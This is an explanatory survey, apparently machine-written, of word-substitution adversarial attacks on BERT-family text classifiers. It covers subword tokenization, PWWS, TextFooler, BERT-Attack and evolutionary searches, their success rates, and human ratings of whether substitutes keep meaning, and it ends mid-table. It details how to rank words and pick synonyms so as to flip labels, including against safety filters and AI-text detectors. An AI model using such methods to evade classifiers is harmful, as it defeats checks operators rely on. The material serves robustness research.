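# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers and the effect of subword tokenization

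## What does a transformer classifier read, and what is a word-substitution attack?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms so that the classifier assigns it to a different class without a human reader noticing any change in meaning. In an example from *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), the attacker replaces "movie" with "film" in the review "The movie was absolutely fantastic and I loved it!", hoping that the classifier will label it negative.

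Many programs use classifiers to sort text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for practitioners, lists uses such as flagging spam, scoring the urgency of support tickets and checking whether a generated reply is safe to display. Chat models could do these jobs too, but according to Roitman they take half a second to five seconds per decision, compared with 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialised model, though the gap varies with model size and hardware. One family of these specialised models descends from BERT, a transformer that Google researchers introduced in 2018. The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models.

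A transformer reads text as tokens, which are entries from a fixed list. Some tokens are whole words and others are only pieces of words. When an attacker replaces a word with another from a thesaurus, a human reader sees one word exchanged for another, but the model may receive four tokens in place of one.

### From text to class scores

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps from raw text to a label. First, a separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 and passes each token's number in that vocabulary to the model. The model uses the number to look up a row in a table it learned during training. The row is a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The model then adds two more vectors to this one. The first represents the token's position in the text, and the second shows which half of a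 paired input, such as a question and a passage, the token belongs to.

Twelve layers follow. Each recomputes every token's vector in the light of all the others, so that the vector for an ambiguous word comes to depend on its neighbours. The tokenizer has also put a special marker token at the front of the text, and the final vector of that marker, call it C, stands for the text as a whole. Classification needs only one more table, W, with one row per class. Multiplying C by each row gives a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities:

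p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a review gets raw scores of 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative". The probability of "positive" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 82%. If a changed word moves the scores to 1.0 and 1.2, the probability drops to 45% and the label flips. The attack succeeds once the correct label scores lower than the other label, even if the wrong label's probability is only 55%, as it is here.

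After the first step, the model works with token numbers rather than spelling. Anything it has learned about how "movie" and "film" are related is stored in their two embedding rows and in the layers above.

### Why whole words gave way to pieces

Earlier neural models took whole words as input. They kept a list of perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 frequent words and mapped every other word to a single "unknown" token, so a rare adjective, a surname and a typing error became identical inputs. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, measured the problem on German. Their training text contained 100 million words, 1.75 million of them distinct, but a list of all the distinct words still left 1,079 words of a test set unknown. German forms new compounds freely, so any fixed list of words will miss some.

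Including a word in the vocabulary does not help much if the word rarely appears in the training data. The 500,000th most frequent word in their training data occurred only twice, too rarely for the model to learn a useful vector. One of their systems kept the 500,000 most frequent words whole and split the rest into smaller pieces. Its translation accuracy fell sharply for words approaching that rank, then recovered just past it, where the splitting began.

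Using single characters as tokens would solve the unknown-word problem, but it would have made the German text five and a half times as long. Subwords are tokens that are only pieces of a word. With about 63,000 distinct tokens, most of them pieces or common words, the text grew by 12% and the test set contained no unknown tokens. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction (2024)* shows that a vocabulary is open, meaning that it can spell any string over its alphabet, if it contains every character of that alphabet.

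Whole-word models still exist. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) presents versions of BERT with vocabularies of 500,000 to 1.9 million words. The drawback is size, since at 768 numbers per word, a table for 1.9 million words would hold about 1.5 billion numbers, while the smaller BERT has 110 million in total.

A subword vocabulary keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) report in *Adv-BERT* that BERT's tokenizer splits "robustness" into its stem and suffix, robust + ness, but splits "adversarial" into ad + vers + aria + l, which don't match its linguistic units. In an example from *Pretraining without Wordpieces*, "lossless" becomes loss + less, so the first piece the model receives is "loss", even when the word is praise, as in "lossless audio".

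### WordPiece, BPE and Unigram

BERT splits words into tokens with WordPiece, which works through a word from left to right and always takes the longest matching piece in its finished vocabulary. BERT marks pieces that continue a word with two hash signs, so "b" at the start of a word and "b" inside one are different tokens. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy vocabulary of six entries, `a`, `abcdx`, `##b`, `##c`, `##cdy` and `##dz`. With this vocabulary, WordPiece splits the word "abcdz" into `a`, `##b`, `##c` and `##dz`.

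1. No entry matches "abcdz", "abcd", "abc" or "ab", so the first token is `a`. The rest is "bcdz".
2. The longest continuing piece that fits is `##b`. The rest is "cdz".
3. `##cdy` fails on its last letter, so the next token is `##c`. The rest is "dz".
4. `##dz` fits, and the word is finished.

The result has four tokens, but "abcdx", which differs only in its last letter, is a single token because the vocabulary contains the whole word. Two strings that differ by one letter can therefore have no tokens in common. Sun and colleagues saw the same thing in BERT, where the typo "inspird" became ins + pi + rd. In "abcz", the tokenizer finds `a`, `##b` and `##c`, but no piece in the toy vocabulary covers the z, so WordPiece discards the three matches and turns the entire word into the unknown token. A vocabulary with every character in both its starting and its continuing form avoids this.

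Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds its vocabulary by merging frequent pairs of symbols. Sennrich and colleagues adapted it from a data compression method, and their published code includes a small corpus in which "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2, "newest" 6 and "widest" 3. The algorithm first splits every word into letters and adds an end-of-word mark, written · below. It then counts all neighbouring pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again.

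| Merge | Pair | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The first count of 9 comes from six occurrences of "newest" and three of "widest". Three pairs tie at 9, and the code takes the one it counted first. Each merge changes the later counts. For example, the pair w + e starts with a count of 8, but the first merge removes it from "newest", so only the two occurrences of "lower" still contain it.

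To tokenize a word, BPE splits it into letters and applies the learned merges in order. After ten merges, "newest" is one token, while "widest", which is half as frequent, is three, wi + d + est·. The word "lower" occurs in the corpus but splits into four tokens, low + e + r + ·, because the merges stopped before its ending was joined. "Lowest" does not occur in the corpus but splits into only two, low + est·. A word's fragmentation, the number of tokens it splits into, depends on how often its parts occurred in the tokenizer's training text, and not directly on how familiar the word is to a human reader.

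*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) proposed the Unigram tokenizer. Unigram starts with an oversized list of frequent strings, gives each a probability, and repeatedly discards the strings whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the training text, always keeping single characters. To split a new text, it multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each possible split and chooses the split with the highest product.

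### One string, many cuts

A vocabulary usually allows more than one way to split a string into tokens. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use a toy vocabulary of all the single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The tokenizer turns "revolution" into one token, which is the word's canonical tokenization because it is the one the tokenizer itself produces. Other splits that spell the same word, such as re + v + ol + ution or the ten separate letters, are non-canonical tokenizations.

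The toy vocabulary allows nine ways to split "revolution". One keeps the whole word as a single piece. The other eight come from three independent choices, since "re", "ol" and "ution" can each be kept whole or split into letters. The number grows quickly with a richer vocabulary. If every substring were an entry, a ten-letter word could be split in 512 ways, and each further letter would double that number.

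Each way of cutting a text into tokens gives the model a different input. Kudo lists five cuts of "Hello World" with their token numbers. Hell + o + world becomes 13586, 137, 255, and H + ello + world becomes 320, 7363, 255, so these two inputs share only their last number.

Someone who can only submit text cannot choose among these cuts, because the tokenizer returns the canonical one for any string. (Steger and colleagues control the tokens directly to test how well models cope with non-canonical cuts.) A word-substitution attack changes the string, and the tokenizer then produces the canonical cut of the new string, which may have more or fewer tokens than the old one. In the toy BPE vocabulary, changing "newest" to "widest" replaces one token with three and moves every later token two positions along.

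### The attack, stated exactly

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives a definition that fits most of these attacks. Let f be the classifier, including its tokenizer, and let X = x₁, …, x_L be a text of L words with true label y. The classifier labels X correctly before the attack, so f(X) = y. Each word x has a set S(x) of allowed replacements, which also contains x itself. The attacker may replace at most R words, each with a member of its own set, and succeeds if the resulting text X′ satisfies f(X′) ≠ y.

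Whether a human would notice the substitutions depends on which words the sets contain. Ye and colleagues expect every text that the sets allow to mean the same as the original, but the mathematics does not guarantee this. In practice, the candidates, the words that may replace an original word, often come from a thesaurus such as WordNet or from the nearest neighbours among word vectors. Some attacks add filters, such as requiring a candidate to be the same part of speech as the original word.

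These limits still allow many possible texts. For a 20-word sentence with four candidate substitutes for each word, changing at most one word gives 80 new texts, and changing up to two gives 3,120. With no limit on the number of changes, there are 5²⁰ possible texts, or about 95 trillion, counting the original. That is too many to try, so an attack also needs a search method to pick which words to change and in what order. Roth and colleagues, following the TextAttack software library, describe any such attack by its goal, permitted changes, search method and constraints. Attacks that look quite different often differ in only one of these four parts.

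A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. For example, it might change words in a political news story so that the classifier labels it as sport. With two classes, there is only one wrong label, so the two goals are the same.

### What the attacker can see

How well an attacker can search depends on what information the classifier reveals. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that needs only the class scores from the classifier under attack. The attacker repeatedly submits a text and reads the scores, and each such exchange is called a query. The scores let the attacker search gradually, because if one swap lowers the probability of the right class from 82% to 74%, the attacker can keep it and build on it.

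An attacker who sees only the label learns much less from the same swap. The label is still "positive" afterward, so the attacker can't tell whether the swap nearly changed it or had no effect.

An attacker with a full copy of the model can compute gradients, which measure how steeply the model's error would rise with a small change in each token's vector. Sun and colleagues used gradients to place typing errors in film reviews. One error in the word with the largest gradient cut BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to about 70%, while an error in a random word left it at 86.1% and an error in the word with the smallest gradient left it at 91.7%. Typing errors are cruder than synonyms, so the size of the drop does not carry over to synonym substitution, but the comparison gives an idea of how much the choice of word matters. Because gradients are computed for tokens, which may be only parts of words,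 the procedure has to find the word that contains the token with the largest gradient before it can change anything.

### How to measure an attack

Attacked accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts, all of them correctly classified at first, whose label the attack changes. If the attacker tries every correctly classified text, one follows from the other:

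success rate = (original accuracy − attacked accuracy) / original accuracy

Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on 1,000 reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses. A BERT classifier trained to separate positive reviews from negative ones labeled 95.6% of them correctly before the attack and 5.1% after it. The attack changed the classifier's answer on 905 of the 956 reviews it had originally labeled correctly, a success rate of 94.7%.

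Dividing the drop by the original accuracy matters when classifiers start with different accuracies. One that falls from 95% to 35% has lost 63% of its correct answers, and one that falls from 70% to 35% has lost half, though both end at the same accuracy under attack.

Two other measures of an attack, both better when lower, are the share of words it changes and the number of queries it makes per text. Li and colleagues compared their attack with TextFooler, the attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), and with an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies using the formula.

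| Attack on BERT, Yelp reviews | Attacked accuracy | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 94.7% | 4.1% | 273 |
| TextFooler | 6.6% | 93.1% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Genetic algorithm | 31.0% | 67.6% | 10.1% | 6,137 |

The first two attacks have nearly equal success rates, but TextFooler changed three times as many words and needed more than twice as many queries. The extra changes give a human reader three times as many chances to notice, and a service that limits or logs its traffic could more easily spot the extra queries.

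The share of words changed also depends heavily on the length of the text. BERT-Attack changed 4.1% of the words in Yelp reviews, which averaged 157 words, and 15.4% of the words in news items, which averaged 43. Both figures come to roughly six or seven words per text.

Papers can report different results for the same attack on the same type of classifier. Li and colleagues found that TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%, a success rate of 85%. Ye and colleagues also ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB reviews, and accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%, a success rate of 78%. Differences in the allowed replacements or in the sample of reviews could explain the gap, so a comparison between two classifiers is safest when one team has attacked both under the same settings.

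## How does an attack choose its words from a synonym dictionary?

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an attack called PWWS on a one-line film review. RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's architecture and longer training, rated "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% probability. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and RoBERTa rated the altered review negative with 56.3% probability.

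An attack chooses which words to change, lists possible replacements for each, discards the unsuitable ones and searches through the remaining combinations.

### Ranking the positions

An attacker who can see class scores can find out how much a word matters by hiding it and querying the classifier again. Let p_y(X) be the probability of the correct class y for the text X, and let X∖i be the same text with word i hidden. The importance of word i is the drop in that probability:

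I(i) = p_y(X) − p_y(X∖i)

The seven-word review needs eight queries, one for the full text and one for each word.

Attacks differ in how they hide a word. PWWS replaces it with an "unknown" token. Whole-word models saw this token often in training, but BERT rarely receives it, so with BERT the procedure partly measures the effect of an unfamiliar token. BERT-Attack uses the mask token, which stood for hidden words during BERT's original training. TextFooler deletes the word, which avoids odd tokens but can leave a broken sentence. If the deletion alone flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance, which moves the word up the ranking.

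When a classifier is very confident, hiding an important word may barely lower the probability, which makes the ranking harder to interpret. With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the two raw scores, and 99.9% corresponds to a gap of about 6.9. Suppose hiding "smart" cuts the gap to 4.0. The probability falls only to 98.2%, although the word accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. In BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues compute importance from the raw score of the correct class, which does not level off as confidence rises.

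*Is BERT Really Robust?* measures how much the ranking contributes by comparing TextFooler with a version that changes the same share of words at random positions. On news items, BERT's accuracy was 12.5% under the full attack and 80.8% under the random version. On single sentences from film reviews, the figures were 11.5% and 68.3%.

Mozes and colleagues got a different result on long reviews. One of their baseline attacks picks positions at random but always inserts the most damaging WordNet synonym. On IMDB reviews, it left RoBERTa with 41.5% accuracy, compared with 41.0% for PWWS, which ranks positions before replacing words. The gap was wider on one-sentence reviews, where accuracy was 68.9% under the random-position attack and 57.4% under PWWS. This is probably because a long review has many positions, so an attack with no fixed limit on changes can make up for bad choices by replacing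 more words.

### Where the candidates come from

WordNet groups words into sets that share one sense, and a word with several senses belongs to several sets. Open English Wordnet, a continuation of the original Princeton database, lists "smart" with "fresh", "impertinent", "impudent", "saucy" and others under the sense "improperly forward or bold". It also lists "sweet" with "odoriferous", "perfumed" and "scented" under "having a natural fragrance". The dictionary therefore supports both swaps in the example, but they use the wrong senses, because the reviewer meant that the comedy was clever and charming.

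PWWS collects a word's synonyms without working out which sense the text uses, then picks the one that most lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label. This rule doesn't penalise wrong-sense synonyms, which may even lower that probability more than right-sense ones. The search can therefore favour a wrong-sense synonym, which changes the text's meaning somewhat.

An attack can find more candidates by using word vectors, which programs learn from the contexts in which words occur. It can take the words whose vectors are closest to that of the original word. But opposites occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors can be close too. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Replacing "expensive" with "inexpensive" might change the classifier's label, but the new label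 could well be right because the meaning of the text has changed too.

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, proposed a repair that both the genetic attack and TextFooler rely on. Counter-fitting takes finished vectors and shifts them to agree with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Two vectors that point the same way have distance 0, and two at right angles have distance 1. Writing d for a distance before the shift and d′ for the same distance afterwards, counter-fitting minimises this cost:

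C = Σ over antonyms max(0, 1 − d′) + Σ over synonyms d′ + Σ over old neighbours max(0, d′ − d)

The antonym term penalizes any pair of antonyms whose vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. For example, a pair with cosine similarity 0.8 has distance 0.2 and receives a penalty of 0.8. The synonym term penalizes any distance between synonyms. The last term penalizes a word for moving away from its original neighbours, which helps preserve information from the text the vectors were trained on.

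Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for the 76,427 most frequent words in a collection of film and television subtitles. Counter-fitting took under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a test set of word pairs ranked by people for similarity of meaning, the correlation between GloVe's ranking and the human one rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Counter-fitting Paragram, a stronger set of vectors, raised its correlation from 0.69 to 0.74.

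Counter-fitting only partly repairs the word vectors. "Afford" is related to "expensive" but cannot replace it, and the neighbours of "British" after counter-fitting include "London" and "BBC". Each word also has only one vector, so "smart" has the same neighbours whether it means clever or cheeky. An attack that uses these vectors therefore needs further filters.

The HowNet database labels the senses of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, which are minimal units of meaning. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) let one word replace another if both are the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. They argue that this yields more candidates than WordNet, which has no synonyms for many words, including proper nouns, and fewer bad candidates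 than word vectors. Because any sense can match, the replacement can still fit the wrong sense of the original word, which is the kind of mistake that produced "odoriferous".

All of these sources contain whole words. BERT-Attack needs no dictionary for its candidates, because it takes them from a masked language model.

### PWWS

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) give the procedure for probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. Saliency is another name for a word's importance.

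1. Replace each word in turn with the unknown token and record its saliency S(i), the drop in the probability of the correct class.
2. Try every WordNet synonym of each word, one at a time, in the original text. Keep the synonym that lowers the probability most, and call that drop ΔP(i).
3. Give each word the priority H(i) = softmax(S)_i × ΔP(i), where the softmax turns the saliencies into weights that add up to 1.
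4. Make the chosen swaps in order of priority until the label changes or no words remain.

PWWS adds one extra candidate when the word is a name. For a place name, for example, it adds the most frequent place name that occurs in texts of the other classes but not in texts of the correct one. To find it, the attacker needs a collection of labelled texts as well as access to the classifier.

The table works through the "smart sweet" review. Mozes and colleagues report the two probabilities in the first and last rows. The rows between are invented to show the arithmetic, on the simple assumption that the combined effect of the two swaps on the score gap is the sum of their separate effects.

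| Text given to the classifier | Gap between raw scores | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| "smart" hidden | 4.0 | 98.2% |
| "sweet" hidden | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| "impertinent" for "smart" | 3.0 | 95.3% |
| "odoriferous" for "sweet" | 3.65 | 97.5% |
| Both swaps | −0.25 | 43.7% |

"Smart" has a saliency of 0.017 and "sweet" has 0.006. If the other five words have saliency 0, the softmax gives "smart" a weight of 0.145 and "sweet" 0.143. Multiplying these weights by the drops of 0.046 and 0.024 gives priorities of 0.0067 and 0.0035, so PWWS replaces "smart" first. Neither swap alone comes close to flipping the label. After the first, the classifier still gives the original label a probability of 95.3%, so PWWS goes on to "sweet".

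The two weights are almost equal because the ratio between two words' weights is exp(S(i) − S(j)). Even if hiding a word takes the probability from 1 to 0, its weight is only 2.7 times that of a word with no effect. When the classifier is very confident, all the saliencies are small and the order depends almost entirely on ΔP.

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on older networks, including a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words. On IMDB reviews, PWWS cut the convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. Ordering the words by saliency alone left 9.6% accuracy but replaced 14.4% of the words, and working from left to right left 10.0% and replaced 15.1%. On this network, the main benefit of the combined priority was that it replaced far fewer words. PWWS lowered accuracy less when there were more classes, and the same kind of network kept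 56.7% accuracy on news items in four classes and 57.7% on questions in ten classes.

### TextFooler

TextFooler takes its candidates from counter-fitted vectors and filters them in several ways. After ranking the words in the text by deletion, it removes stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when". In the film review, this leaves "smart", "sweet", "playful", "romantic" and "comedy".

TextFooler takes the most important remaining word and collects up to 50 nearest neighbours whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word's vector. This threshold excludes antonyms whose vectors counter-fitting has pushed to a right angle, since their cosine similarity is 0. TextFooler then keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original, which would remove a verb like "afford" as a substitute for "expensive". Next, it inserts each remaining candidate into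 the sentence and compares the two versions using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector. It discards candidates that change the sentence vector too much.

TextFooler substitutes each remaining candidate into the sentence and queries the classifier. If any candidates flip the label, it picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that gives the correct class the lowest score and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

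PWWS measures every swap against the original text, while TextFooler measures each new swap in the text as it stands after the earlier ones. In the table above, "odoriferous" lowers the probability by 2.4 points when measured against the original text. With "impertinent" already in place, it lowers the probability from 95.3% to 43.7%, a drop of more than 50 points. Both attacks use the original text to decide the order in which to replace words, but TextFooler's choice of candidate can take earlier changes into account.

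*Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that removing TextFooler's sentence filter lowers BERT's accuracy under attack on film-review sentences from 11.5% to 6.2% and reduces the queries per text from 166 to 131. Some of the substitutes are worse, however. For "place" in "a south of the border melrose place", the filtered attack chose "spot" and the unfiltered one chose "mise". For "expressive", the filtered attack chose "affective" and the unfiltered one chose "diction". Changing the filter's threshold can therefore raise or lower the success rate of the same attack on the same model.

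### The genetic attack and the particle swarm

PWWS and TextFooler are greedy, meaning that they make whichever change looks best at each step and never undo it. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that keeps many altered versions of a text at once and combines the most promising to make new ones.

One attack picks the word to replace at random instead of ranking words by importance. Words with many close neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors are more likely to be picked. The attack takes up to eight neighbours within a fixed distance and uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words. It then queries the classifier with each and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

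The attack makes 60 such changes independently, each to a separate copy of the original text, to form the first generation. If none of these versions flips the label, the attack keeps the best one unchanged and creates 59 children to complete the next generation. It draws two parents for each child, favouring versions with a high probability of the wrong label, and takes each word from one parent or the other at random. Suppose one parent has changed only "smart" and the other only "sweet". A child inherits both changes with probability 1/4 and neither with probability 1/4, so the population can also lose changes that didn't help. Each child then receives one more substitution.

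The process runs for at most 20 generations. Each generation takes up to about 300 queries because the attack tries four candidates for each child and reads a score for each version, so it can need thousands of queries per text.

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic attack against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews cut to 100 words and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version with the same candidates succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. They capped the changes at 20% of the words, so the genetic attack could change only one word of the "smart sweet" review, because two of its seven words would be 29%.

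The *TextAttack* (2020) library, which many later studies use to run these attacks, reproduces most of these settings but takes neighbours from counter-fitted Paragram vectors instead of GloVe. Its version of PWWS also has separate constraints against changing stop words or changing the same word twice.

Zang and colleagues combined their HowNet candidates with particle swarm optimisation. This search also keeps 60 versions of the text for up to 20 rounds, but it moves them towards the best texts found so far instead of breeding them. It records each version's own best text and the best text found by any version. In each round, a version may copy words from both. Early on, it copies mostly from its own best text, which spreads the search out, and later it copies mostly from the shared best.

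The attack makes random substitutions to add variety, with probability 1 − 2m, where m is the share of words already changed. The probability is 43% for a version of the film review with two altered words, and it falls to zero once half the words have changed. Zang and colleagues report a 100% success rate against a bidirectional LSTM classifying IMDB reviews.

### What the attacks did to BERT and RoBERTa

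By 2020, researchers wanted to know whether attacks that had cut older networks' accuracy to almost zero would do the same to BERT. That year, Li and colleagues tested BERT on the Yelp reviews and three other classification tasks.

| Texts | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | Queries | After genetic attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 6.6% | 743 | 31.0% | 6,137 |
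| IMDB reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 1,134 | 45.7% | 6,493 |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 357 | 51% | 3,495 |
| Real or fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 4,403 | 58.3% | 28,508 |

Converted to success rates, TextFooler's results range from 80% to 93%, and the genetic attack's from 40% to 68%. The genetic attack was tested on only 50 texts each for IMDB and fake news, so those rates could easily be off by ten points. Even so, it flipped only about half of BERT's correct answers on film reviews, compared with 97% of an LSTM's. TextFooler's success rate fell less between the two models. *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that TextFooler left an LSTM with 0.3% accuracy on film reviews.

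The genetic attack changed a smaller share of the words in all four sets, so its weakness may be partly due to the limits on what it may change rather than to its search. The fake-news results combine attacks in both directions, but *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that TextFooler could easily make a classifier take a real article for a fake one and had much more trouble with the reverse.

RoBERTa held up better than older networks in the tests by Mozes and colleagues. On IMDB reviews, PWWS reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 93.4% to 41.0% and an LSTM's to 1.6%. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews that average 17 words, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 57.4% under PWWS and to 40.8% under the genetic attack. This means that PWWS flipped about 40% of RoBERTa's correct answers on SST-2, and the genetic attack 57%. The "smart sweet" review comes from SST-2, so it shows PWWS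 succeeding on a dataset where it failed more often than not.

WordNet may have too few useful synonyms for a text that short. Swapping in random synonyms without looking at the classifier's scores left RoBERTa with about 87% accuracy on both sets. Most of the damage therefore came from using the scores to choose words, and little came from unfamiliar vocabulary.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still measure robustness with the same attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, which also alters single characters. One reason it gives is that the TextAttack library has little support for methods newer than 2021. Research also continues on evolutionary search, the family that includes the genetic attack, as in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

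The highest recent success rates for TextFooler come from *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), which benchmarks defences on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a 2020 variant of BERT). On SST-2, TextFooler cut the accuracy of an undefended encoder from 91.5% to 6.6%, a success rate of 92.8%, using only about 90 queries per text. On MR, another set of film-review sentences, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 3.9%, a success rate of 95.4%.

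The attack looks stronger here than it did in 2019, when TextFooler left BERT with 11.5% accuracy on MR and used twice as many queries. A looser sentence filter would lower both accuracy and the number of queries, as removing the filter did in the 2019 test. A different encoder or sample could also contribute. The figures show that these models have not become safer since 2019, but they are weak evidence that the attack has improved.

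Success rates are lower on other tasks. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports TextFooler success rates of 64% to 67% on one of its datasets, against classifiers from the BERT family. TextFooler cut the accuracy of the classifier trained only on that dataset from 78% to 26%. A2T, a faster attack designed to produce training examples, succeeded on only about 25% of the inputs that the same classifier had labeled correctly. A success rate therefore depends on both the attack and the classifier, and a low rate may only mean that the attack used little computation.

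*Modeling the Attack* (2025) provides a less direct measurement for a newer encoder, ModernBERT, released at the end of 2024. The paper tested it as a detector of AI-written text that had already been trained on altered texts. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen AI-written text higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, was about 0.998 under simple character changes and 0.962 under synonym replacement.

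This small loss is an average over all thresholds, and it can understate the loss at the strict thresholds that a real detector needs. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the detector caught 53% of the AI-written ones under a mixture of word-level changes. The synonym replacement used here differs from PWWS and TextFooler, so these results do not give a success rate for either attack. They do suggest that ModernBERT remains sensitive to changes of wording even after training against them.

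Against undefended BERT-generation encoders, TextFooler's success rate in 2025 ranged from about two-thirds to 95%, depending on the task and settings. These rates can't be used to estimate its success against large language models that classify texts by answering a prompt. The attacks could work the same way on those models if the service returns the probability of each answer, since p_y(X) would then be the probability that the model answers "positive". If the service returns only the answer, PWWS and TextFooler have almost no information to rank by.

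## Do the substitutes keep the meaning?

The success rates given so far count every changed label as a successful attack. But if the new words turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one, the classifier should change its label. An attack exposes a mistake only when a human reader would still give the altered text its original label.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Most papers require the altered text to mean the same as the original, because texts with the same meaning should have the same label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out an exception in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. If the task is to sort passages into modern and Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

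Conversely, a text can lose its meaning but keep its label. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reprints a news item about the dioxin poisoning of Viktor Yushchenko, a Ukrainian presidential candidate. PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage", so a scientist "analyzed his lineage". The sentence is wrong, but a reader would still label the item world news. In a film review that Morris and colleagues quote, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". There the original label probably no longer fits either, since a baffling and sappy film sounds like a bad one.

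Labels depend on more of a sentence's meaning in some tasks than in others. In natural language inference, the classifier decides whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, and a single small word can determine the answer. In an example from Li and colleagues, one sentence claims that all of the rooms have balconies, and BERT-Attack changes the other from "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". BERT's answer changed from "contradiction" to "neutral". Whether that is a mistake depends on whether "many" rules out "all" as firmly as "some" does.

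### What readers think of single substitutions

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowd workers to judge the substitutions one at a time. They ran four attacks on BERT classifiers for AG News, which contains news items in four topics, and for Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. The attacks were TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, takes its candidates from a masked language model.

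For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 pairs of original and substitute words without any context. Five workers rated each of another 100 pairs within an 11-word window of the text, with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") through 5 ("somewhat agree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

| Attack | Mean rating, words alone | Rated above 5 | Mean rating, in context | Rated above 5 |
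|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

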